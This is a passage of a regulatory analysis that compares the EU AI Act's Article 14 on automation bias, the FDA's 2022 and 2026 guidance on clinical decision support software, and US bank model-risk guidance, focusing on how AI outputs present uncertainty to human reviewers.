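Case law on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers fully automated decisions, gives the broad reading some indirect support. The EU's Court of Justice considered that article in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test was whether SCHUFA's credit score had decisively determined the lending decision, even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could satisfy Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making an automated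 decision under the GDPR. The two laws have different wording and place duties on different parties, but a court that looked at the score's actual influence under the GDPR might also find a notice in a manual insufficient under Article 14.

The broad reading fits Article 14 better, because the narrow one makes the word "effectively" almost redundant. But the broad reading is vague about what a provider must change, and no court or regulator can enforce it until December 2027 at the earliest.

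### An unusual provision with little explanation

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, a systematic error in human thinking. The Act names no other cognitive bias. They point out that reviewers are subject to others, including confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. They also mention *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust software less than a person even when the software is more accurate.

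The drafting history hardly explains the choice. The Commission's first draft of April 2021 already mentioned automation bias, but its introductory recitals gave no specific examples. Laux and Ruschemeier found the fullest explanation in an opinion of the European Parliament. In it, Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, referred to experiments, and called for "safety by design" and trained human oversight to "overcome" automation bias. The final recitals left this explanation out. Parliament's language would have supported the broad reading, because design is the provider's job and overcoming a bias takes more than knowing about it. Its omission makes it harder to argue that the legislators agreed on the aim of overcoming automation bias.

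They suggest that the focus on one bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy. The Act would then treat wrongly rejecting the AI's advice as less serious than wrongly following it. They also suggest that the Act may use the weak word "aware" because researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias in high-risk uses and how to prevent it.

Laux and Ruschemeier's most practical criticism is that the duty falls on the provider, which is the wrong organisation or at least not the only right one. Article 14 follows the EU's product safety law, which places most duties on whoever makes the product. But many suspected causes of automation bias, such as tiredness and workload, are outside the provider's control. The provider of a CV-sorting tool cannot stop an employer from giving one recruiter 400 applications in a morning. Laux and Ruschemeier think point (b) is arguably aimed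 at the interface and the instructions, which the provider does control.

This mismatch is less of a problem for communication style, because the provider has the duty and usually also chooses how the system words its advice. But a hospital that writes its own instructions for a language model, telling it to be brief and reassuring, has taken over part of the design.

### Proving that the bias occurred

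A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a large fine, but someone first has to prove the breach. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if providers must effectively enable awareness of automation bias, its occurrence could be evidence that they failed. They also show that the bias would be hard to prove, since one bad decision is rarely enough. Psychologists usually demonstrate it with experiments, and restaging a company's whole review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Standardised tests might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well a similar test for unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour.

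Often there is also no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring. A provider states that its software invites candidates from every group to interview at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result fails the provider's own test. If the recruiter accepts the list, this could be over-reliance on the software or a sensible judgement that the gap is only one person. EU discrimination law would not settle the question by calculation either, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics.

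For now, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only workable form of proof. A psychologist could examine what reviewers had learned about the bias, or check the time stamps for signs that they were approving cases too quickly to read them. Good records would be essential, and AESIA recommends that the system store both the action it proposed and the one the person finally took.

When a language model recommends a dose, a log that contains only the dose might not be enough. Two doctors could receive the same recommendation in very different words, and their cases would look identical in the log. An expert who wanted to know whether the wording influenced the doctors would need the full message as it appeared on the screen.

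### Guidance and the draft standard

Much therefore depends on documents that explain how to comply. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, which deal only with whether a system is high-risk. In them, the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for such systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers. The guidelines that would cover Article 14 have yet to appear. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is also consulting until January 2027 on a related template, which certain deployers will use to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

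The Spanish guide is more specific. It dates from December 2025, grew out of a pilot programme with companies, and is not legally binding. For point (b), it recommends training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider builds this mode and the deployer uses it, but only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in real use could harm a patient.

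This goes well beyond a notice because it checks what people do, but AESIA presents it as a test of the reviewer. If half of the doctors miss the wrong dose, the obvious response under the guide is more training. The guide does not suggest rewriting the message. The same mode would work well for comparing messages. A provider could show one group of doctors a terse version and another a tentative one, include the same errors in both, and count how many each group caught. It would also have to include correct doses, to see whether either version made doctors reject good advice.

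For point (c), the guide recommends moving from general information to details, adapting the language to each kind of user, and using counterfactuals, which explain what would have changed the result. For example, a family that the welfare software turns down could learn under what conditions it would have qualified. Adapting the language is the guide's clearest measure on how an output is presented, but it is meant to make the text understandable, and an understandable text can still be overconfident.

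A European standard could matter more than either kind of guidance. According to the European Parliament, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026, the standard on quality management was out and the others were still in development.

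The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and opened it to public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Its table of contents lists a clause called "Automation bias and human factors", with separate parts on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, and another clause on support for interpreting outputs and training material for reviewers.

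The separate heading for testing gives some support to the broad reading, because it suggests that the drafters saw awareness as only part of the job. Laux and Ruschemeier had called testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubted that legislators or standards bodies would want to require something so expensive for every high-risk system. They proposed that the standards at least refer to current research on how people work with AI, or include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. How much the new clause requires will depend on who must run the test, which users it must involve, and whether a bad result obliges the provider to change the interface.

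Less promisingly, the draft's whole clause on automation bias, including testing, fits on a single page, according to the page numbers in DIN's contents list. The clause on biometric identification runs over three pages and contains the only heading that mentions interface requirements. Other clauses may still cover interfaces under more general headings, and the drafters can revise the text in response to the comments.

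## What does the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support require?

Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems that the EU already regulates as high-risk. Under US medical device law, by contrast, software may fall outside device regulation altogether if a doctor can properly review its recommendations.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes guidance on how it interprets this exemption. Under its 2022 guidance, whether the exemption applied could depend on the form of the software's answer. Software could qualify if it gave a doctor a ranked list of treatments, but not if it named a single treatment from the same data. The FDA relaxed this policy in January 2026.

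### How software leaves device regulation

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which took five kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Most are fairly mundane, such as software for hospital administration or for storing patient records. The fifth is clinical decision support, and it is exempt only if it meets four criteria. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance, the FDA explains them roughly like this:

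1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or raw signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

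Criteria 1 and 2 cover the software's input data, while criteria 3 and 4 bear on communication style because they cover the output and what the reader can do with it. The statute refers throughout to what the software is "intended" for, so a developer does not have to prove that doctors review the basis for each recommendation.

A function that meets all four criteria can reach doctors without FDA review. If it fails any of them, it is a device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Developers apply the criteria to their own products, and in a webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA staff invited those who were unsure to ask the agency. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return a function to regulation, after public comment, if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.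 Software that gives this kind of advice to patients or their carers remains a device in any case.

The FDA's interpretation of the four statutory criteria is not legally binding. Every page of the guidance carries the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and a developer can satisfy the statute another way.

### The 2022 test: one answer or several

The FDA published its first final guidance on the criteria in September 2022, after drafts in 2017 and 2019 (FDA, 2022). It interpreted Criterion 3 much more narrowly than the statute's broad wording, under which almost any advice "supports" or "provides" a recommendation. To meet the criterion, software had to offer information and options without giving "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". It also could not support urgent decisions, or replace or direct the professional's judgement.

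The FDA justified this by citing automation bias. It argued that the bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options or complete information, because users are more likely to accept it without considering other evidence. A prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, would therefore pass Criterion 3, but a specific course of treatment would fail.

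This made one part of communication style, the number of options presented, a legal test. At the FDA webinar, a developer asked about software that suggests treatments for back pain and lets the doctor choose between physical therapy, medication and a procedure. The developer wanted to know whether options of such different kinds counted, or whether the software needed several of one kind. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA answered that the product sounded as if it was "on the right track".

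The evidence for preferring lists is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey's review supports the FDA's view. But in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a ranked list, a format the 2022 guidance accepted, misled the radiologists more than a single diagnosis did.

### Why stating a probability could bring software under regulation

The FDA's 2022 guidance counted any risk score or risk probability for a specific disease as a "specific output", which fails Criterion 3. It treated a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease the same way, so hedged wording did not help software meet the criterion.

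Suppose that software reads the record of a patient with a cough and suggests pneumonia, bronchitis and heart failure, in that order. This is a prioritised list, which the guidance allows. If the developer adds the software's estimates of 45%, 40% and 15%, the doctor learns that the first two diagnoses are almost equally likely, which is a good reason to examine the patient again. But on a literal reading of the guidance, stating a risk probability for specific diseases makes the software a device, so the developer could avoid regulation by deleting the numbers.

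This is an odd incentive for a policy against automation bias, since a confidence figure can alert a reviewer to a doubtful answer.

There is a reasonable case for the FDA's approach, though. A doctor can check a list of diagnoses against the symptoms but cannot check whether a 45% risk should have been 20%. A precise number may also look more scientific than it is. Treating risk scores as devices still allowed their use, and meant the FDA might examine the evidence for a score before doctors relied on it. However, developers could easily avoid that scrutiny by designing their software to give doctors less information.

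The rule also applied less broadly in practice than its wording suggested. At the webinar, Sophia Bessias of Duke Health asked whether it covered established risk scores, such as the Wells score for a blood clot in the lung. Jessica Paulsen of the FDA replied that, under a separate policy, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for simple calculations that doctors routinely use, including risk scores from clinical guidelines. The rule therefore mattered most for new scores, such as those from machine learning.

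Law firms criticised the FDA's interpretation on legal grounds. Ropes & Gray noted in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) that the tests for specific outputs and urgent decisions were new and could narrow the exemption. King & Spalding argued in *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that these tests conflicted with the statute, which requires only that software support or provide recommendations.

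King & Spalding have the stronger argument on Criterion 3, because its text does not mention probabilities, urgency or the number of options. Congress addressed over-reliance in Criterion 4, which requires that professionals not "rely primarily" on the software. The FDA has since moved its discussion of automation bias to that criterion.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, mainly to delete leftover references to urgent decisions under Criterion 3. The two final versions compare as follows:

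| Matter | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score or probability | Always a specific output, so it fails Criterion 3 | No general statement, and the FDA leaves some risk scores unenforced |
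| Urgent decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Mainly under Criterion 3, and likelier with a single answer or under time pressure | Under Criterion 4, and likelier under time pressure |
| Amount of information | Adequate background in plain language | The same, with the most relevant information first and no overload |

The new policy on single recommendations is *enforcement discretion*, meaning the law still applies but the agency does not intend to enforce it. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides for an FDA webinar, Faruq and Deoras (2026) describe each example in this group as meeting "all criteria except for Criterion 3". The FDA has therefore kept its interpretation of the statute but stopped acting on part of it. A developer gets most of the benefit of an exemption but less security, because the FDA could change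 its policy again without a change in the law.

The guidance's examples are permissive and include software that recommends a specific antibiotic, drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, or assigns someone with chronic back pain to a single course of care. Another example is software that offers several possible diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

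That example depends on the software being well calibrated. If it underestimates the chance of other diagnoses, it will remove them from the screen too often, and the doctor will not see what is missing. Yet the FDA does not set a threshold for "highly improbable" or ask the developer to show that the software's probabilities are accurate.

It is also unclear how strictly to read the FDA's condition that only one option is clinically appropriate. In the warfarin case, fosfomycin is a reasonable second choice, so software that showed only nitrofurantoin would seem to fail the condition. But the FDA's examples include the antibiotic software, even though doctors often have more than one suitable antibiotic.

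Small differences in how software frames its advice can also affect whether it counts as a device. In the FDA's 2022 webinar, staff said that software was a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy result to identify a specific chemotherapy drug. The 2026 guidance lists as exempt a very similar function, in which software uses the same kind of data to tell the doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. The legal distinction makes sense because the exempt software states a fact about the drug's label, while naming the drug as the treatment is advice. But a busy oncologist who sees one drug name on the screen may not treat the two messages very differently.

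The FDA does not explain in the 2026 guidance why it dropped its statement about single answers. The change is defensible when only one option is good, because adding poor alternatives to satisfy a rule would waste the doctor's time and might mislead them. But the FDA cites no research showing that single answers are safer than it thought in 2022.

### The lung-transplant example

One of the FDA's examples of how the 2026 policy applies to probabilities is software that estimates a patient's risk of death or complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. The software uses the patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence. A health professional reviews the estimate while planning the operation and discussing it with the patient.

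Suppose clinical decision support software shows an 18% risk of death within a year. Under the 2022 guidance, this number was a specific output and failed Criterion 3. Faruq and Deoras confirm that it still fails in 2026, but the FDA places the software in a group for which it does not enforce its requirements.

The FDA then changes the example so that the software predicts death during the operation or the hospital stay. It uses near-real-time measurements of the patient's body so that staff can step up care immediately. This version might show the same 18%, but it remains a device on which the FDA will focus its oversight. According to Faruq and Deoras, this is because it fails Criterion 4.

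The two cases differ in the time available, though the number on the screen could be the same. A transplant team planning an operation can look up the studies, notice that the patient is older than most people in them, and discount the estimate, but an anaesthetist with a collapsing patient has no time to do this. (Near-real-time measurements might also count as a "pattern" under Criterion 1, but the slides do not give that as a reason.) In another variant, the planning software fails Criteria 1 and 2 because it also uses medical images or genetic data whose relevance is not well established.

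Regulating time makes sense because independent review requires it, but the boundary between urgent and non-urgent decisions is vague. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke pointed out that developers could lengthen the period that an algorithm predicts, and asked how many hours or days would make a decision non-urgent. O'Leary said that the FDA had no single cut-off because the answer depends on the disease and the setting. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not enforce its requirements for software that predicts future heart attacks and similar events, but it treats the same software as a regulated device if it predicts them for the next 24 hours.

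The FDA does not say whether the planning software in its example should show a range around its estimate, or whether it should express the result as an 18% risk of death or an 82% chance of survival. A surgeon and a patient deciding together might react differently to the two wordings.

### What Criterion 4 requires on the screen

Criterion 4 governs presentation more directly than any other part of the guidance. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by disclosing the software's purpose and intended users, the patient data it needs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. They should describe the algorithm in plain language, including the general method, the data used and the results of any clinical validation studies. A doctor could then judge whether the software was tested on patients like her own.

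The developer may put all of this in the labelling, which includes written material that accompanies the product. The output itself must include relevant information about the patient, with "other knowns/unknowns" such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The FDA says this context may help professionals assess the strengths and limits of a recommendation.

In one of the guidance's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if, among other things, it explains how the patient matches the criteria in clinical guidelines and reports whether the record is missing any expected data. In another, software that tracks how far a patient with lung disease walks each day should point out days without data and unusually variable measurements.

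Other examples fail because they omit information the doctor needs to check the reasoning, which a large data set or a list of options cannot replace. One suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it does not adequately disclose which parts of the record it uses, how independent its test data were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another gives a ranked list of treatments for depression but does not provide the full studies behind the ranking.

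The three warfarin messages would probably satisfy the recommendation on unknowns, because each reports the missing kidney test. They would also do well on Criterion 3, because each names a second choice and the FDA lists drug interaction warnings among its exempt functions.

The FDA's examples depend on what the software recommends and from which data, not on the grammar of the sentence. The word "directive" in Criterion 3 therefore does not distinguish the two messages, even though the terse one opens with the command "Replace with nitrofurantoin". The guidance does not address praise, warmth, human-like manner or unjustified certainty.

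A sentence the FDA added in 2026 comes closest to regulating how software presents its answers. It describes presenting the information needed for independent review in a way that "promotes usability and avoids information overload", with the most relevant information first and more detail available as needed. This could favour the tentative message over the terse one, which leaves the missing test until last. The developer of the terse version could reply that the whole message is only a few lines long and would not overwhelm any doctor.

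The FDA also says, as it did in 2022, that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their product meets Criterion 4. If developers used these tests to compare wordings, as they could with the Spanish agency's "forced error" mode, the tests could influence communication style without any rule about tone. But the FDA does not specify when a test is necessary or what it should measure, so a developer could ask doctors only whether they found the explanation clear.

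Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that fluent explanations can make wrong answers more convincing to lay readers, so clarity would be a poor test for language models. Criterion 4 requires far more than a fluent paragraph, but a developer might be tempted to let the model write the "basis" for each recommendation. That text could sound like a summary of the evidence without giving the real reason for the recommendation.

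The FDA also recommends links to sources for drug information. Such links did better than explanations in the same experiment. Software that warns about drug interactions should prominently display its source and link directly to a trusted, current reference, such as the official drug label.

### How good is the FDA's evidence on automation bias?

The 2026 guidance still defines automation bias and describes errors of both commission and omission. It no longer includes the claim about single answers, and urgency is the only circumstance it lists as making the bias worse. It cites one source, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on decision support for time-critical systems.

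That is weak support for a rule that decides which medical software the FDA oversees. A conference paper on aerospace systems cannot show how much time a doctor needs to review a recommendation, which is what developers want to know. The paper may well be right about time pressure, and it is plausible that people check less when they have less time. Research on medical software existed, such as the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, although it did not mainly compare calm and urgent decisions.

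Excluding urgent decisions from the exemption will not protect patients if their doctors over-rely on software even when they have the time and the means to check it. Whether doctors review the basis for a recommendation will depend partly on how the software presents it, but the FDA no longer mentions any feature of the output that could make automation bias more likely.

### Software that remains a device

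A product that fails one of the criteria does not necessarily face stricter rules on wording. In the CDS guidance, the FDA expressly leaves device requirements to other documents. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that developers describe the user interface when they apply to market a product, and explain in the labelling how the AI works, how well it performs and what its limits are. The interface description gives the FDA a chance to see how a device presents its answers, which it does not have with exempt software. But the recommendations concern whether users can understand the device, and the draft is no more binding than the CDS guidance.

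### The federal rule on AI "model cards"

A separate federal rule has required more disclosure about some of the same software, but most of that requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software with a predictive tool, such as a score for the risk of readmission, had to give users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. These included who built and funded the tool, its training data, known risks and performance, and how the developer would monitor it.

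People often call this set of facts a *model card*. The California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label in a letter to ONC. The rule covered documentation of the tool as a whole, and the attributes did not include how the tool should word its advice about a particular patient.

ONC then proposed to remove the model cards as part of a wider deregulation known as HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports two reasons: nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful, and removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some force for doctors treating individual patients. But the cards could still help a hospital choose a tool, and the requirement was introduced only in 2025, so the lack of evidence does not show that it was useless.

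ONC adopted the final rule in October 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

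The two changes of 2026 overlap for some software, such as certain long-term heart risk scores built into a hospital's certified record system. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for these scores, and ONC will no longer require model cards for them. Developers still have a reason to disclose much of the information a model card would contain, because the FDA's policy covers only software that meets Criterion 4. But the FDA only recommends what to disclose, and developers initially decide for themselves whether their products meet the criterion.

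## What do bank model-risk rules require?

In 2011, US bank regulators encouraged banks to show decision-makers a range of estimates instead of a single number. They dropped that advice in April 2026, in new guidance that also excludes language models. The 2011 advice was nearly the opposite of the FDA's 2022 guidance, which gave software developers a reason to remove probabilities from the screen.

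A bank model might estimate how likely a borrower is to default or what a bond is worth. *Model risk* is the possible harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. For 15 years, the standard US text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is known as SR 11-7. The guidance names two main sources of model risk: errors in the model, and people who use a sound model wrongly or misunderstand its limitations.

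The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' models "confidently produced wrong results" with too little independent challenge. Valuation models produce numbers, not prose, so any confidence came from the precision of the figures and from the people who passed them on.

### Who challenges a model

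The 2011 guidance centres on *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they did not build the model and the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. They also need enough technical knowledge to criticise the mathematics and enough standing to get managers to act on their findings.

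Much of this work is *validation*, in which staff who generally neither built nor use the model examine its theory and data, monitor its performance, and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. The regulators wanted banks to review each model at least once a year.

The validator studies the default model as a whole and is not a reviewer in the sense of Article 14. The loan officer who sees the model's estimate for one borrower is a model user. Effective challenge protects the loan officer from a bad model, but much less from an occasional bad estimate by a good model.

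The regulators warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending, for example, has little reason to dispute a low estimate of default risk. This differs from automation bias because the officer may distrust the model and still like its answer, so better wording on the screen would not solve the problem.

The guidance comes closest to addressing individual decisions in a passage on *overrides*, cases where a user ignores, alters or reverses the model's output. Banks were supposed to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how those cases turned out. If users overrode the model often, or consistently improved on it, the regulators took this as a sign that the model needed revising. The passage does not cover branches that never override their model, a pattern as ambiguous as the Spanish police's 95% acceptance rate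 for VioGén.

Bank validation is stronger than the FDA's guidance in one respect, because it checks whether stated probabilities are accurate. In *back-testing*, validators compare a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period they did not use to build it. If a model gave 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default and 80 of them defaulted, the real rate was twice the stated one, and the bank should find out why. This tests the model's calibration, and it works because the forecasts are numbers. Validators could not back-test a phrase such as "a comfortable level of risk" until someone decided what default rate it meant.

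### Reports, ranges and spurious precision

The 2011 guidance also covered how a model's results were reported to decision-makers. The regulators described a model as having an input component, a processing component that produces the estimates, and a reporting component that "translates the estimates into useful business information". Banks were supposed to validate all three, including in models they bought from vendors. A misleading report could therefore count as a fault in the model even if the calculation behind it was correct.

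Reports used for business decisions were supposed to be clear and comprehensible. Their writers had to consider that modellers and decision-makers often have different backgrounds and may interpret the same contents differently. Validators were supposed to check that reports were accurate, complete and informative, and that they included suitable indicators of the model's performance and limitations. If a bank could not validate a model before using it, it had to disclose that in reports to users and senior managers. These rules covered communication within a bank, unlike rules on how brokers address customers.

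The regulators wrote that a range of estimates for different scenarios and assumptions can give decision-makers important indications of how accurate and stable a model is. They also wrote that using a range instead of a single figure "can be a useful way to signal model uncertainty and avoid spurious precision". For example, a default probability of 4.37% is spuriously precise if the data are barely enough to distinguish 3% from 6%.

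This advice on stated confidence is more direct than anything in Article 14 or the FDA's guidance. But the regulators wrote only that ranges "can" help, and did not tell banks when to show one. The passage also cites no evidence on how executives or loan officers read ranges. Some might pick the end that suits them, which is a danger if users mostly challenge the results they dislike.

A bank can also account for uncertainty by adding a safety margin to the model's estimate, so that 4% reaches the loan officer as 6%. The regulators accepted this kind of conservatism in moderation, but they wanted banks to define it, measure it and tell users about it. They warned that too much of it can lead users to discount the model's outputs. An officer who suspects a hidden margin may subtract too much to correct for it. Kim, Liao and colleagues found a similar problem in their hedging experiment, where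 some hedges made lay readers less accurate when the AI was right.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC's own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's examination handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

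There was a reasonable case for a shorter text. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more prescriptively than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. The cuts affected some subjects much more than others:

| Matter | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
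| Definition of a model | A method that produces quantitative estimates, including the component that reports them | A complex method that produces quantitative estimates, with no mention of reporting |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and the standing to effect change |
| Validation | Generally by people who neither built nor use the model | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's structure |
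| Comparison with real outcomes | Detailed advice, including on back-testing | Kept in shorter form |
| Reports to decision-makers | Clear, comprehensible and checked by validators | No equivalent advice |
| Uncertainty in estimates | Ranges can signal it, and users should know about safety margins | No mention of ranges, but users benefit from communicating limitations |
| Overrides | Evaluate the reasons and track the results | No equivalent advice |

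Most of what remains on communication is in one sentence, where the agencies write that users "benefit from understanding and communicating limitations". In the same sentence, they recommend monitoring a model's performance and supplementing its output with other analysis. A loan officer could communicate a limitation by telling the credit committee that the model used to predict loan defaults was built with data on few bakeries. But the sentence is about people who use the output, and it includes no recommendation that the report's designer show that limitation on the screen. It is also very hard to breach, because the agencies describe communicating limitations as beneficial without recommending when or how to do it.

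The agencies kept firmer guidance on models used before validation. If an urgent business need leads a bank to use such a model, sound practice includes informing "relevant stakeholders" of its limitations, though the bank still chooses the form of the warning.

The agencies do not explain why they dropped the advice on ranges and reports. Many banks may keep following it after writing their policies around it for 15 years. But the guidance always centered on effective challenge, and without the passages on reports, it is now almost entirely about expert review of models.

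### What falls outside the new guidance

Under both versions, a tool counts as a model only if it produces quantitative estimates. In a 2011 footnote, the regulators added that banks should also subject more qualitative approaches to "a rigorous control process". The 2026 guidance is weaker on this point, leaving each bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for any tool outside the scope. Prose leaves more room for style than other kinds of output and is also the least likely to make a tool count as a model.

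The agencies also explicitly exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion depends on the technology rather than the output, so a language model that answers "4%" is out of scope even if an ordinary machine-learning model that gives the same figure is in scope.

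The exclusion is partly defensible. The *American Banker* article accepts that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to language models created uncertainty and slowed their use, but it objects that the agencies removed a poorly fitting framework without replacing it. The article argues that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges generative AI, and that the bank will have to work out the answer alone.

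The guidance has little force even where it applies. It contains no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner could not criticise a bank merely for showing loan officers the figure 4.37% on its own. But if misleading estimates had led the bank into reckless lending, the examiner could act on the lending and on the weak controls that allowed it.

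The guidance is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to smaller banks only if they are unusually exposed to model risk.

The 2011 text was guidance too, but it seems to have carried more weight in practice. Orrick says banks spent substantial amounts to comply with it. *American Banker* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That conclusion meant Congress could review the guidance, but it did not make the guidance binding on banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

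### What examiners ask about generative AI

In April 2026, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December, so it is not yet clear whether they will ask how these systems present their answers.

Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination. Examiners ask what technical limits banks place on their AI systems and how they structure human review. The agencies treat these questions mostly as fact-finding and have not required particular practices.

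In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. The framework focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers older kinds of AI. Its 16 components include controls on human review, testing, performance monitoring, and reporting and transparency.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from a person who monitors the system and can step in. How closely people should be involved depends on factors such as the possible consequences, whether the bank can reverse them, and how many cases there are. These distinctions concern when a person reviews the system's work and what power that person has. Morrison Foerster's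 summary describes the reporting component as covering reports to management about incidents, important changes and who is accountable for each system. The summary does not mention how a system should express doubt to the person who reads its output.

The framework also has less force than even the April guidance might suggest. Morrison Foerster points out that it establishes no supervisory expectations for banks. Much of its advice describes what a bank "may" do. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Many oversight mandates require about as much, but the disclosure doesn't describe the draft or how hard it was to find mistakes in it.

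Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Broader definitions in the UK, Canada and Singapore

Regulators elsewhere have been less inclined to exclude language models. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 defines a model as a quantitative method but allows its output to be qualitative. A language model arguably fits this definition, since it uses statistical calculation to produce prose. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

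Canada's banking regulator finalised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover generative AI and AI agents.

A broader definition of a model subjects more systems to validation and governance, which could be valuable for a language model that nobody would otherwise test. It does not by itself specify how such a system should express uncertainty. A bank could validate the facts in an AI-written memo without considering whether the memo's tone discourages questions.

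### One borrower, two outputs

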